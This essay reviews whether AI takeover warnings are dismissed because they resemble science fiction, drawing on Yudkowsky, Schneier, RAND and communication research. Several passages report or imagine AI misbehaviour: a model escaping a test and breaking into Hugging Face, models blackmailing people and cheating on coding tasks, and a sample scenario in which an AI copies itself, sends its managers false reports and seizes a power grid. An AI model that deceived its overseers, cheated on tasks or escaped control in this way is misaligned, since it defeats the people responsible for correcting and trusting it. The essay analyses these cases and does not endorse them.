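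Yudkowsky argues that stories are bad forecasts even when the writer is conscientious. Some of the distortion comes from what audiences enjoy. He quotes Bostrom asking when anyone last saw a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct without warning. That may be much more probable than human heroes beating an army of robots, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch. A deeper problem is that a story cannot express uncertainty. In Yudkowsky's example, a novelist has to choose what a hero carries into an alien spacecraft, and can't write that it is a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%.

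A person who starts by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has picked out one extremely specific possibility for no good reason. Yudkowsky calls it a "100-bit proposition", which means roughly that it is one of 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely alternatives. Narrowing those to four would take 98 bits of evidence. That narrowing is nearly all the work of finding the truth, and someone who debates whether *The Matrix* will come true has skipped it.

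Hardly anyone believes the films. Nobody took shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the *Terminator* story. Yudkowsky thinks people instead treat the film as an illustrative historical case, as if it had happened on another planet, so that it is "not believed, but it is available". He once did this himself when someone cited a weak character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence about brain-computer interfaces. He objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was treating the novel as a real case.

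He criticizes people who draw conclusions about AI from films, but his rule applies equally to the science-fiction objection. Under that rule, an invented story like *The Terminator* is not evidence for or against the claim that machines will attack us.

Yudkowsky's stories are also no reason to think that the events in them will happen. A third of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a story about a fictional AI named Sable, as Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. A story like that can only make an argument easier to follow or show that its steps fit together.

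### Movie-plot threats

The security expert Bruce Schneier has complained about film-like scenarios for years for almost the opposite reason, his view that people take them too seriously. In *Beyond Security Theater*, Schneier (2009) defined a movie-plot threat as "an overly specific attack scenario".

*Terrorists Don't Do Movie Plots* (Schneier, 2005) describes threats such as anthrax spread from crop dusters and terrorist scuba divers. Such vivid details frighten people, who then want officials to do something visible. "We must protect the Super Bowl" is a more stirring demand than a general call for better defences. But defending against one plot only works if you guess the right one. If a government spends billions protecting subways and the terrorists bomb a bus, it has wasted the money. Schneier would rather spend it on intelligence, investigation and emergency response, which help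 whatever the plot turns out to be.

Schneier expects film-like detail to make a threat seem greater, but people who want an audience to take a new technology seriously tend to worry that such detail will make it seem less real. Ian Reynolds (2023) quotes General John Shanahan telling Congress, about military AI, that people had to believe "it's real and not just science fiction". Shanahan was promoting the technology, but those who warn about AI have the same fear about their scenarios.

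Neither expectation comes with measurements, and both could be right because they concern different comparisons. Schneier compares a specific threat with a vague one, whereas the worry about AI concerns two equally specific accounts, one of which reminds people of a film. Detail could make a warning more gripping while its resemblance to *The Terminator* makes it less credible.

It probably also matters whether the audience already believes the attacker exists. Americans in 2005 already believed in terrorists, and the precautions Schneier mocked mostly followed real attacks. Passengers had to take off their shoes, for example, because a man had tried to blow up a plane with his. A film plot about terrorism therefore only adds detail to a danger people already accept. Many listeners doubt that an AI could attempt a takeover, so more detail about its plans gives them more to disbelieve. If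 this explains the difference between the two cases, Schneier's prediction should become more accurate for AI as incidents accumulate.

The two sides also measure different things. Schneier was mainly concerned with fear and spending, and a scenario can increase both even if hardly anyone thinks it is likely.

His practical advice applies to AI better than his claims about psychology do. After a false alarm about a shooter at Kennedy Airport, he wrote in *Terrorist False Alarm at JFK Airport Demonstrates How Unprepared We Really Are* that defending against that particular plot made no sense, but that police needed training for that kind of event in general. Someone can likewise think the bioweapon ending of *AI 2027* is very unlikely to happen as written and still want better monitoring for new diseases.

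### The critics' case without the films

Some people who call AI catastrophe a fantasy also make complaints that don't depend on the comparison to film. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), for example, Ball accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere but objects that they offered little to support their claims. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he cited a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Ball thinks the interviewer should have asked whether that was all Coxon had, since anyone could have made up the same story without inside knowledge. He writes that Hubinger's figure of more than 10% seemed "plucked out of thin air". Fortune (2026) made a similar complaint about Coxon, adding that he named no project that anyone could shut down.

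Ball is right about the number. Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the risk at 10% to 20%, said that people who give such estimates are "just giving you their gut feeling", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). In The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz contrasts two studies. Nine forecasters gave a 30.5% chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200, while a group of 89 superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) and other experts gave a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100. She concludes that the predictions vary so widely because "we are clueless". The different questions and dates explain some of the gap, though surely not all of it. But being clueless is no reason to settle on a low number, and Véliz's claim that the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth goes beyond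 her conclusion that we are clueless.

Ball also objects that journalists hardly ask where the claims come from. In his Prospect essay, he writes that they assume the people who build AI must know best. This is a debunking argument aimed at testimony. If it succeeds, Hubinger's opinion should count for less, but the danger would be as likely as it was before he spoke.

Heidy Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, a CNN report from September 2026, she says that scientific claims must be falsifiable to differ from religious ones: "You need to be able to prove or disprove them." A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show that it is wrong.

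The headline claims do badly on this test. No observation could refute "AI could kill everyone some day". Hubinger at least gave a period of ten years, but if everyone is alive in 2036, he can say he thought that outcome more likely. A single outcome also can't refute the superforecasters' 0.38%, or any other probability for an event that can only happen once. Neither side's headline claims can meet Khlaaf's standard, so it makes more sense to apply it to the parts of a scenario.

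She says an AI could not simply hack its way to a nuclear launch because nuclear facilities are "air-gapped", or physically separated from the public internet. She points out that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, had to enter on a USB drive. The air gap is a real obstacle that people can study, but Stuxnet got past it because a person brought in the drive. This raises the question of whether an AI could persuade or trick people into helping it.

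Eric Xing, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon with a doctorate in microbiology, makes the equivalent point about viruses. He told CNN that anyone can find blueprints for chemical weapons online, but that the weapons are not everywhere, because they are hard to make and governments control the supplies. He wants "this chain of physical evidence" before anyone legislates.

### Replies to the missing mechanism

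One reply is to explain how AI could cause human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer describes how he and two colleagues at RAND, all sceptical, hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this. They concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. A single pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. A combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would then have to find the communities that had isolated themselves. A few hundred megatons of certain industrial greenhouse gases would make the whole planet uninhabitable.

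The team concluded that an AI would need four things: the goal of causing extinction, control of the physical systems involved, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep going after society collapsed. Vermeer thinks this would be immensely hard, but on whether AI will one day kill us all, he writes, "It is not absurd to say it could." He also opposes shutting AI development down, so it is hard to accuse him of slanting the analysis to support a campaign. His study covers only whether an AI that tried to cause extinction could succeed.

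Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, replies that the details don't matter. He told CNN that he worries about an AI that could start from almost nothing and end up with weapons more advanced than ours. He has a point, because anyone can predict that a chess grandmaster will beat a beginner without being able to predict the moves. But that prediction is based on many past games, and there is no comparable record for superintelligent AI. Xing calls appeals to an unfathomable superintelligence "handwaving", which seems a fair criticism when they are used to argue for a particular law.

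In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander bases the case on a trend instead. He recalls that Pinker, a psychologist, doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that AI systems would get much more intelligent, and that each new generation then did things the sceptics had said AI couldn't do. Alexander sees no good reason to expect the improvement to stop just short of human ability. People can check this claim every few months, and so far it has held up well. But it supports only one part of a takeover scenario, because a system can be more capable than any human and still do what its operators want.

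Barnett and colleagues push hardest on the question of what such systems would want. They run an AI company, Mechanize, and open by remarking that their critics think their work will destroy the world, so they have an obvious interest in the answer. They say that Yudkowsky and Soares make no testable predictions about the systems that come before superintelligence, which makes the theory "functionally unfalsifiable". When Yudkowsky and Soares list AI models that blackmailed people or cheated on coding tasks, the three reply that this behaviour is distinctly human, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is that AIs will have alien drives.

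That is a serious answer, but it is hard to reconcile with the charge of unfalsifiability. They also write that the theory would most naturally predict AIs caught plotting to kill everyone, and that such plots are rarely, if ever, seen. If the theory predicts something that hasn't happened, it is testable and is doing badly. They have better grounds for saying that Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpret the theory whenever the evidence looks bad for it. Both sides could remedy this by writing down in advance what they expect the next few generations of AI to do.

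Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* asks for better evidence from people who warn about AI, using an example from 1942. Scientists on what became the Manhattan Project wondered whether an atomic explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. Although the idea would have been easy to laugh at, Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether the reactions could release energy faster than the air would lose it. They found that the reactions could not, and the first bomb test went ahead three years later. But the physicists who did the calculation were building the bomb themselves, and they didn't wait for someone else to prove the danger.

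## Perceived realism and the effect of labelling a story as fiction

A scenario can have good evidence behind it and still sound invented. Communication researchers study this impression as perceived realism, the degree to which an audience judges a story to be possible, typical of the real world and consistent with itself. Much of the interest comes from public health. *A Multidimensional Approach for Evaluating Reality in Social Media* (Cho, Li and Lopez, 2024) cites research in which anti-drug advertisements persuaded viewers more when they seemed realistic.

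### What makes a story seem real

People mean several things by "realistic". Participants in the focus groups for Hall's *Reading realism* (2003) called a television programme realistic if it was emotionally engaging, and also if it didn't contradict itself or leave anything jarringly unexplained. Even a series about dragons could be realistic in both of these senses.

Cho, Shen and Wilson (2014), in *Perceived Realism*, separated five dimensions by studying how people responded to messages on three topics. The dimensions are easiest to tell apart in an example. Suppose someone writes this takeover scenario:

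*In 2029, an AI system that runs experiments for a large company copies itself to rented computers. It pays contractors to look after them and sends its managers false reports. Over the next year it gains control of the company's money, and then of the regional power grid. By the time the government finds out, nobody can switch it off.*

A reader might score it like this:

| Dimension | What it asks | Score | Reason |
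|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Could this happen? | Middling | An AI model has already escaped from a test, but holding a power grid against opposition is much harder |
| Typicality | Is this the kind of thing that happens? | Very low | No AI system has ever taken over a power grid |
| Factuality | Did these events take place? | Very low | They are set in the future |
| Narrative consistency | Does the story hang together? | Fairly high | Each step gives the AI what it needs for the next one |
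| Perceptual quality | Does it look and sound real? | Low | It is a bare paragraph with no people or places in it |

Each of these scores is debatable, but any one can change without the others changing. A film studio could give the story superb perceptual quality without making it any more plausible. A good engineering study could make it more plausible, but its typicality would stay very low, because the first event of its kind can't be typical.

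The dimensions also seem to affect audiences differently. Cho, Shen and Wilson found that plausibility predicted people's emotional involvement, while typicality predicted whether they identified with the characters. Consistency and perceptual quality predicted how good people thought the message was. All three reactions predicted attitudes. If the same pattern held for takeover scenarios, a plausible but atypical one could frighten readers who didn't identify with its characters. However, the study correlated people's responses with one another, so it cannot show that making a story more plausible would change their attitudes.

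Typicality may be the most important dimension for the overall impression. In experiments that Shapiro (2003) ran with a colleague, participants rated more typical stories as more real. When viewers used dials to rate television moment by moment, their ratings of reality closely followed their ratings of typicality. Takeover scenarios do worst on typicality, which is also the dimension the absurdity heuristic relies on.

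*Fictionality and Perceived Realism in Experiencing Stories* (Busselle and Bilandzic, 2008) offers a theory of when audiences notice a lack of realism. As people follow a story, they build a mental model of its setting, characters and events. They start by assuming that the story's world works like the real one and then keep track of the differences. They have no reason to think about realism until something doesn't fit the model, at which point they start to argue with the story and lose their absorption in it.

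A story can seem unrealistic because it conflicts with the real world or because it is inconsistent with itself. Busselle and Bilandzic give the example of a policeman in 1960s East Berlin who answers a mobile phone. This would seem wrong to readers unless the story explained that he belonged to a secret agency with technology decades ahead of its time. On this theory, readers of a takeover scenario will accept strange events if the story explains them, but will stop finding it realistic at the first event it fails to explain, such as nobody noticing the electricity bill.

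What seems realistic also depends on the genre. Yoda, the old Jedi master in *Star Wars*, would seem unrealistic with a handgun but seems realistic with a light sabre, although no such weapon exists. Calling a forecast "realistic" can therefore be misleading. A reader who treats *AI 2027* as a thriller may find it realistic for a thriller without having considered whether any of it will happen.

Busselle and Bilandzic also suggest that viewers who find a horror film too upsetting may remind themselves that it is fiction. If so, some people may call a takeover scenario science fiction because it frightened them, though this is only a conjecture. The objection could then come from people who find the scenario hard to bear as well as from those who find it silly.

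Many people now encounter AI warnings as social media posts. The 48 young adults in Cho, Li and Lopez's focus groups judged the realism of social media posts partly by whether the poster seemed sincere and whether the post matched their own experience. Some also looked at how many other people had approved of it. They tended to treat personal disclosure as a sign that a post was real. Coxon's resignation post might seem sincere, since he had just given up his job, but it describes events that nobody has experienced.

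### The same story as fact, fiction or fake

The simplest way to test whether fiction is less persuasive is to give everyone the same story and change only what they are told about it. Researchers call this information paratext, and it includes the word "novel" on a cover and the disclaimer at the start of a film.

People say that the label matters. Appel and Malečkar, in *The Influence of Paratext on Narrative Persuasion* (2012), asked 135 students what they would expect from a news story, a fictional story and a fake story, meaning an untrue one intended to deceive. On a five-point scale, the students rated news 4.15 for trustworthiness, fiction 2.71 and fakes 1.70. They expected fiction to be the most absorbing.

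Labelling a story as fiction tends not to make it less persuasive to the people who read it. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock found in 2000 that a story persuaded readers about equally well whether it was called fact or fiction. They then presented the story as a dream, which should have made it an even worse guide to reality, but Appel and Malečkar recount that this made no difference either.

Appel and Malečkar suspected that "dream" was too ambiguous, because dreams can reflect real life, so they tried "fake" instead. They recruited 186 adults from a British online panel. Most of them read "Murder at the Mall", a story of about 970 words in which a psychiatric patient kills a child with a knife, and the rest read an unrelated story by the same author. Everyone then answered questions, scored on a seven-point scale, about whether psychiatric patients are dangerous. Higher scores meant a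 stronger belief that they are.

| What people read | Readers | Average belief | Difference from unrelated story (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated story | 70 | 3.90 | – |
| Murder story, labelled fiction | 40 | 4.94 | 1.12 |
| Murder story, labelled non-fiction | 36 | 4.79 | 0.96 |
| Murder story, labelled fake | 40 | 4.46 | 0.59 |

The story had a large effect on readers' views under every label. The effect was slightly larger when the story was labelled fiction than when it was labelled non-fiction, but the difference could be due to chance. Readers who had been warned that the story was fake still shifted their views about three-fifths as much as those who thought it was true.

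The groups were small, so the study can't rule out that labelling a story as fiction modestly weakens its effect on belief. A 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two labels, calculated from the published averages, runs from 0.29 points in favour of non-fiction to 0.59 points in favour of fiction. The story labelled non-fiction raised belief by 0.89 points, so a difference of 0.29 points in its favour would mean that the fiction label removed about a third of the effect.

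Other studies mostly agree. *Can fictional stories beat the congeniality bias* (Appel, Gabel and colleagues, 2025) reports that a meta-analysis by Kurt Braddock and James Dillard (2016), which pooled results from many experiments, found no evidence that fictional stories change beliefs less than factual ones. The paper also lists some studies in which the label did affect how people processed a story.

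*Amazing but true* may be one of the exceptions. Participants read story synopses, short accounts from websites, or narratives about relationships and war, and the results suggested that readers rely more on factual stories than on fictional ones when they update their ideas about reality. This fits common sense, but it is hard to give one such result much weight against a meta-analysis.

People claim to care whether a story is labelled as fiction, but the label makes little difference. One explanation in Busselle and Bilandzic's article is that understanding a statement and accepting it are initially the same act, and that disbelief takes extra effort. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues found that people interrupted while processing information were more likely to mistake false statements for true ones than the reverse. Similarly, a reader who is busy following a murder story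 has little attention left for doubting it.

Busselle and Bilandzic add that people store the fact that a story is fictional as one more detail about it. Because the plot rarely brings this detail to mind, its connection with the rest of the story weakens. This could help explain why stories sometimes become more persuasive with time. *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* (Appel and Richter, 2007) tested for this effect. The same process would produce what Yudkowsky described, where people think of a film when the subject is AI even though nobody believes it.

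The researchers measured a general belief about psychiatric patients, which seriously limits how far these findings apply to takeover scenarios. Nobody asked the readers of "Murder at the Mall" whether the murder had happened, and those who had the fiction label presumably thought it hadn't. The equivalent belief about AI would be "AI systems can be dangerous", which readers might well take from a story they know is invented. A fiction label bears much more directly on whether they would also come to believe "AI will take control by 2030".

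The label does seem to affect whether people want to read a story. Most of these experiments hide this effect because the researchers gave people a text to read. Appel, Gabel and colleagues showed 1,326 British and American adults a short summary of a story about a photographer who meets a refugee. They described the story as either journalism or fiction and asked people how much they would like to read it. The average was 4.68 out of 7 for journalism and 4.25 for fiction, a difference of about 0.27 standard deviations.

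The researchers expected people to be more willing to read stories that went against their views if the stories were fictional. This didn't happen with stories about refugees, or in a second experiment on religious faith with 1,316 people. So calling a warning fiction may put off some readers without attracting those who would normally avoid its message.

The "fake" label may matter more for AI warnings than the "fiction" label. In Appel and Malečkar's experiment, a story labelled fake absorbed readers less than one labelled fiction and was 0.48 standard deviations less persuasive. The story labelled fake also did worse than the one labelled non-fiction among people who enjoy thinking hard, though not reliably in the whole sample. A critic who says that AI companies find doomsday stories useful for recruiting is hinting that the stories are dishonest. If this one experiment is a guide, that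 hint does more damage than comparing the stories to *The Terminator*.

### A forecast that feels like fiction

The takeover scenario *AI 2027* is presented as a forecast, but critics complain that it reads like fiction. *Please Help Me; All I Want to Know Is* (Schreier, 2004), an article about how audiences judged the horror film *The Blair Witch Project*, separates the type of product (fact, fiction or a hybrid) from how plausible its content is and how realistic its presentation seems. Labelling a story as fiction changes only the product type.

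"Murder at the Mall" is set in a shopping centre, and readers already knew that murders happen and that psychiatric patients exist, so they could treat the story as fiction and still find everything in it familiar. *AI 2027* is presented as an account of the real future, but it contains events that readers know mainly from films. The label studies tested stories like "Murder at the Mall", so their reassuring results may not carry over to stories like *AI 2027*.

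In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues describe a study in which Rapp and colleagues (2014) placed the same information in ordinary or fantastic story worlds. People later used information from both kinds of story to answer questions about the real world, but they used it less when it came from the fantastic ones. *Meaning Through Fiction* suggests that a fantasy or science-fiction setting may help people keep what they read separate from what they know.

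A science-fiction setting may also make people read less carefully. In a 2017 experiment by Chris Gavaler and Dan Johnson, cited by Schwerin, Lenhart and Richter in *The Influence of Paratext on Readers' Perception of Stories and Narrative Experiences*, readers of a science-fiction version of a text put less effort into drawing inferences and understood it less well than readers of a realistic version. Gavaler and Johnson called this "the genre effect". But changing a setting changes many words, so something other than genre could explain the difference. In a later experiment, they turned a passage into science fiction by changing a single word, and found that the qualities of the text mattered more than readers' expectations of the genre.

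Careless reading would make a takeover scenario that depends on a chain of reasons less convincing, because readers would remember details such as the robots but miss the reasons. It could also help a weak scenario, because readers would miss gaps that a careful reader would notice.

In all these experiments, people knew they were reading stories. For a direct test, researchers would tell everyone that they were reading a serious forecast, then give half of them a version with elements that recall a film, such as an AI with a menacing name or a last-minute attempt to shut it down. The two versions would have to be equally detailed, because extra detail by itself makes a story less probable.

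Readers in *Amazing but true* preferred stories presented as non-fiction, but they also preferred stories whose writing made them seem like fiction. A takeover scenario has both features. This hints that reading like fiction may bring a forecast more readers, though they could enjoy it without believing it.

### What openly fictional stories can change

Film plots can affect what people think even though film-makers don't ask anyone to believe them. Jones and Paris ran three experiments on dystopian fiction, the genre of oppressive future societies that includes *The Hunger Games* (*It's the End of the World and They Know It*, 2018). They consistently found that it made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence.

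Jones and Paris also found no evidence that such gloomy stories reduce trust in government or the feeling that ordinary citizens can influence politics, though many people would expect both effects. Guessing the effect of *The Terminator* from its plot would therefore be rash. Their results also concern what people think is justified, which can change even when what they expect to happen does not. A film about an AI takeover could make drastic measures against AI companies seem more acceptable to viewers who still thought a takeover very unlikely.

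The main experiment in *Meaning Through Fiction* used a much gentler story. Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned students to watch one of two full-length films and analysed answers from 56 of them. *Robot & Frank* is about an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia who befriends the robot that looks after him. *Safety Not Guaranteed* is about journalists sent to interview a man who claims to have invented a time machine. Both films are science fiction, so the experiment compared a film with a robot to one without.

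Students who had seen *Robot & Frank* rated their idea of what a humanlike care robot is and does a full point clearer on a five-point scale. The difference was almost as large two weeks later. But they were not reliably more willing to use such a robot. They scored 0.16 points higher on willingness, with a standard error of 0.25, so the true effect could have been from a fall of about a third of a point to a rise of two-thirds.

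The researchers argue that the film had an indirect effect. Students with a clearer idea of the robots were more likely to feel that the robots fitted into their own lives, and those who felt this were more willing to use one. Students were randomly assigned to see the film or not, so we can conclude that it made their idea of the robots clearer. The later steps are correlations, though, and students who already liked robots may have answered both sets of questions favourably.

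Showing people a film to help them picture an AI risk could run into the same problem. The film may give them a clearer picture without making them more inclined to act. Appel, Krause and colleagues suggest that understanding a new technology better can also put people off it, and that a film about dangerous machines might have produced more negative results than one about a helpful robot.

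## How the public uses science fiction when thinking about AI

Most people already know the plot of films about dangerous machines. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 university students in Budapest about AI and robots, and 50 of them brought up science fiction unprompted.

That number alone is weak evidence for or against the science-fiction objection. A person might mention *The Terminator* to explain why they are worried, to explain why they aren't, or as shorthand for a robot uprising.

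### Imagining a future and expecting it

Vicsek and Pinter spoke to 30 students between October 2021 and April 2022 and to another 30 between October 2024 and February 2025. ChatGPT came out between the two waves. The students were 19 to 23 years old, and none was studying science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Only 15 said they liked science fiction.

The interviewers asked the students to imagine a very bad future and a very good one involving AI and robots, regardless of how likely either was. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the students expected to happen. The separation matters because someone can describe a robot war in detail without believing it will happen.

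More than half of the students said the negative future was easier to talk about than the positive one. When imagining it, many thought first of *The Terminator*, and others named *The Matrix* or the television series *Black Mirror*. One described people running from flames and fighting robots, then admitted that this was probably from a film whose title he didn't know. Descriptions of the positive future were mostly short and vague, with better healthcare and robots that wash the dishes. Vicsek and Pinter call this asymmetry the "AI futures imagination gap".

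But the students mostly thought the film-like disasters were unlikely and the modest conveniences achievable. They least expected the futures they found easiest to imagine, so they were not simply judging whatever came to mind easily to be probable. They seem to have allowed for where the images came from, and several remarked that films need conflict to attract an audience.

One student said he found the positive future easier to imagine because he thought it more likely and wanted it to happen. He may have expected that future before he pictured it, and the same may be true of the tourists who could easily picture floods.

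The interviews with the 50 students don't show that five people in six think of films whenever AI comes up. The students had 30 to 60 minutes in which to mention a film, and they were asked for a nightmare about robots, a request likely to prompt one. Shorter tasks produce far fewer references. *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian review of research on science fiction and AI, describes two American studies in which the figure was 11%. In one, Paul Brewer and colleagues looked at how people described AI in a national survey. In the other, Karim Nader and colleagues asked for a single word, and some participants answered with a fictional machine such as HAL 9000 or R2-D2.

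### Films as shorthand

About a third of the Budapest students used a film as conversational shorthand. One student, asked to describe a distant negative future, said only "Like the Matrix!" The shorthand works even for people who haven't seen the film. Another student said he had never watched *The Terminator* but that it had influenced him anyway.

The idea of fiction as shorthand comes from earlier research on other technologies. Hughes and Kitzinger (2008), in *Science fiction fears?*, ran 20 focus groups on genetically modified crops, stem cell research and nanotechnology with 133 people in England and Wales. The participants named more than 40 books and films. Frankenstein came up in about half of the groups. Participants often mentioned it to express a general worry that scientists are arrogant or are meddling with nature, and few were applying the novel's plot.

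Someone who says "Skynet" may mean only that letting machines control weapons would be unwise. A critic who replies that killer robots can't travel back in time is then rebutting a claim the speaker didn't make.

People can also use the shorthand to ridicule a fear. One participant, Olive, said the term "Frankenfoods" always made her laugh because it made her think of monster carrots chasing people down the street. Another woman had heard her partner read aloud from a novel about malevolent nanobots struggling to get into a car. She wondered why the nanobots didn't go through the air vents, since the smell of manure gets in that way.

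Both women were making an everyday version of the science-fiction objection, and Olive's joke shows its weakness. Participants who disliked GM crops worried about what they were eating and about the power of companies such as Monsanto, and nobody in the groups was afraid of what the carrots themselves might do.

### Do the fears come from films?

*Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps speakers' arguments about AI risk, attributes to two speakers a full version of the claim that the public borrows its fear of AI from science fiction. They argue that a century of fiction about robot takeovers has taught people to see a takeover as the logical next step, and that people also treat robots as if they were human and overestimate their intelligence. They conclude that the public's fear reflects culture rather than a rational assessment of the danger.

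Hughes and Kitzinger's findings are awkward for this argument. Their participants were most uneasy about GM crops, although they could think of hardly any fiction about them. When pressed, some suggested *The Day of the Triffids* and "Jack and the Beanstalk". Nanotechnology worried them least, and many knew it mainly from fiction. In British newspapers over six months, 26% of articles on nanotechnology referred to fiction, compared with 9% of those on GM crops.

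Three technologies are too few to show that fiction calms people, and GM crops differed from nanotechnology in other ways, most obviously in that people eat them. But if films alone determined what people fear, the order should have been reversed.

The participants also rarely relied on a film alone. Those who thought a fictional danger might come true usually cited real events as well, such as the thalidomide scandal, mad cow disease or the invention of the nuclear bomb. Only one group in 20 based its whole understanding of a technology on films. Its members had never heard of stem cell research, and they assumed that a human clone would be the same age as the original and think the same thoughts. After the researcher explained the science, they concluded that films had misled them and asked scientists to educate people like them.

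AI could be different, since films about it are far more common than films about crops. Pintér describes a 2015 survey of 1,541 American adults by Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee. Respondents who watched more science fiction were more afraid of robots and AI, even after adjusting for demographic differences. This fits the borrowing claim, although a survey like this can't show that the films came before the fear. Brewer's team, however, found that watching science fiction did not by itself predict whether people supported AI. Support was higher among fans who followed technology news and lower among fans who often talked about technology.

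Pintér also recounts Kitzinger's 2010 argument that science fiction gives scientists an alibi, because they can dismiss the public's fears as coming from films instead of debating them. Kitzinger also noticed a double standard, since scientists who think gloomy films mislead the public are often happy for hopeful ones to inspire experts. The alibi argument applies to some replies to AI warnings, but not to those that blame films and then go through the evidence.

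### A kernel of truth

The overwhelming majority of Vicsek and Pinter's students found science fiction about AI at least partly plausible. Only two said it was highly realistic, and six said it was entirely unrealistic. One student said that the films all have "a little bit of truth in them" but are "terribly amplified".

They accepted the general idea that people might become too dependent on machines or lose control of them, but rejected the specific plots. The Linda experiment shows why this distinction is sensible.

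So only a minority of these students were outright dismissive. But the interviewers asked about films, not whether a forecast like *AI 2027* is harder to believe because it resembles one. A student who finds some truth in *The Matrix* could still dismiss a researcher who predicts something similar.

Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns about AI "precisely because they resemble sci-fi plots". They offer this as an implication of their findings and did not measure how often it happens, so their study is not evidence that the science-fiction objection is common.

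The closest thing they observed was what they call a boomerang effect. A few students thought that films were too negative about AI and became more positive about it in reaction. Such a person might also distrust a serious warning that sounded like one of those films, but could just as easily distinguish between Hollywood and an engineer's report. We can't tell from a few interviews which is more common.

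Hughes and Kitzinger found that people were selective about which parts of science fiction they believed. Their participants repeatedly called the benefits in films realistic and the dangers laughable. They pointed out that the flip phones in *Star Trek* had become real, and they looked forward to cars that would park themselves. They took "grey goo", the scenario in which tiny robots overrun the world, much less seriously.

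Some of this asymmetry has a reasonable explanation. People had seen gadgets from films go on sale, but nobody had seen grey goo, and a phone changes the world much less than grey goo would. Still, the asymmetry should worry anyone who says "that's science fiction" only about the parts of the future they dislike.

### Possible, but not for another century

Many of the Budapest students placed the disasters they knew from films 100 to 200 years in the future. Vicsek and Pinter call this temporal distancing, in which a student accepts that such a disaster could happen but puts it so far off that nobody has to act now. They cite psychological research suggesting that people are less motivated to act on threats that seem distant.

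Temporal distancing is easy to confuse with the science-fiction objection because both can leave people unconcerned. But a student who expects machines to take over in 2150 already accepts that a takeover is possible, so more arguments for that will change little. Evidence about how fast AI is improving might change the student's mind, as might a reason to think that preparing would take decades. Someone who believes the danger is 150 years away wouldn't be foolish to want to spend money on something else first.

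The resemblance to films may not be why the students chose such distant dates. The interviewers had asked about long-term visions, 50 to 100 years ahead, which may have encouraged everybody to think in centuries. The bad futures also involved larger changes, which anyone would expect to take longer. They typically featured sentient machines and the collapse of civilisation, while the good ones resembled the present with better household appliances. A fairer comparison would be between an AI takeover and an equally drastic but pleasant change, such as AI curing every disease.

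Vicsek and Pinter worry that these vivid, remote dangers distract people from nearer ones, such as job losses, misinformation and biased algorithms. The students did say less about the nearer dangers, but the interviewers had asked them to imagine the distant future. We can't tell whether they said less because they were preoccupied with robot uprisings or because of the questions they were asked.

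### What changed after ChatGPT

Several students in the first wave had used nothing more advanced than digital assistants such as Siri, which they didn't regard as real AI. They often had little besides films to base their ideas of AI on. By the second wave, many had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney, and they relied less on science fiction. They talked more about misinformation, jobs and whether automated decisions are fair.

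Some students felt that using AI exposed how much the films exaggerate. Others thought that if ChatGPT could already hold a fluent conversation, the old fears might have some basis.

In 2021 and 2022, students often assumed that AI would not produce real art for the foreseeable future, if ever. Three years later, that belief had largely disappeared, and some students were worried that AI was already taking over artistic work.

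Each wave of interviews involved different students, so the comparison can't show that any individual changed their mind, though several said they had. Something other than ChatGPT might also have changed over those years. The last interviews took place in February 2025, before the AI hacking incidents of 2026.

Sixty students from one city can't represent the public. They were young and educated, and Vicsek and Pinter note that earlier research has found less fear of AI in such groups. The interviews are much better evidence of the different ways people use films than of how common each use is.

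### How often people give science fiction as a reason

*Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports a 2023 survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities that counted how often people raised the objection. Rethink Priorities showed 1,101 Americans a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Respondents said whether they agreed and explained why in their own words.

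About 31% disagreed, which was 342 people. The researchers sorted their explanations by theme, and one comment could count under several themes.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed | Approximate number of people | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | 123 | 11.2% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | 80 | 7.3% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | 74 | 6.7% |
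| Humans will control AI | 8.8% | 30 | 2.7% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | 30 | 2.7% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% | 17 | 1.5% |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% | 10 | 0.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% | 2 | 0.2% |

Only about ten people, roughly 1% of respondents, mentioned science fiction. That is a small number to generalise from, and the respondents came from an online panel that did not represent the whole country. But even if the true share were several times larger, science fiction would still be far behind the most common reasons.

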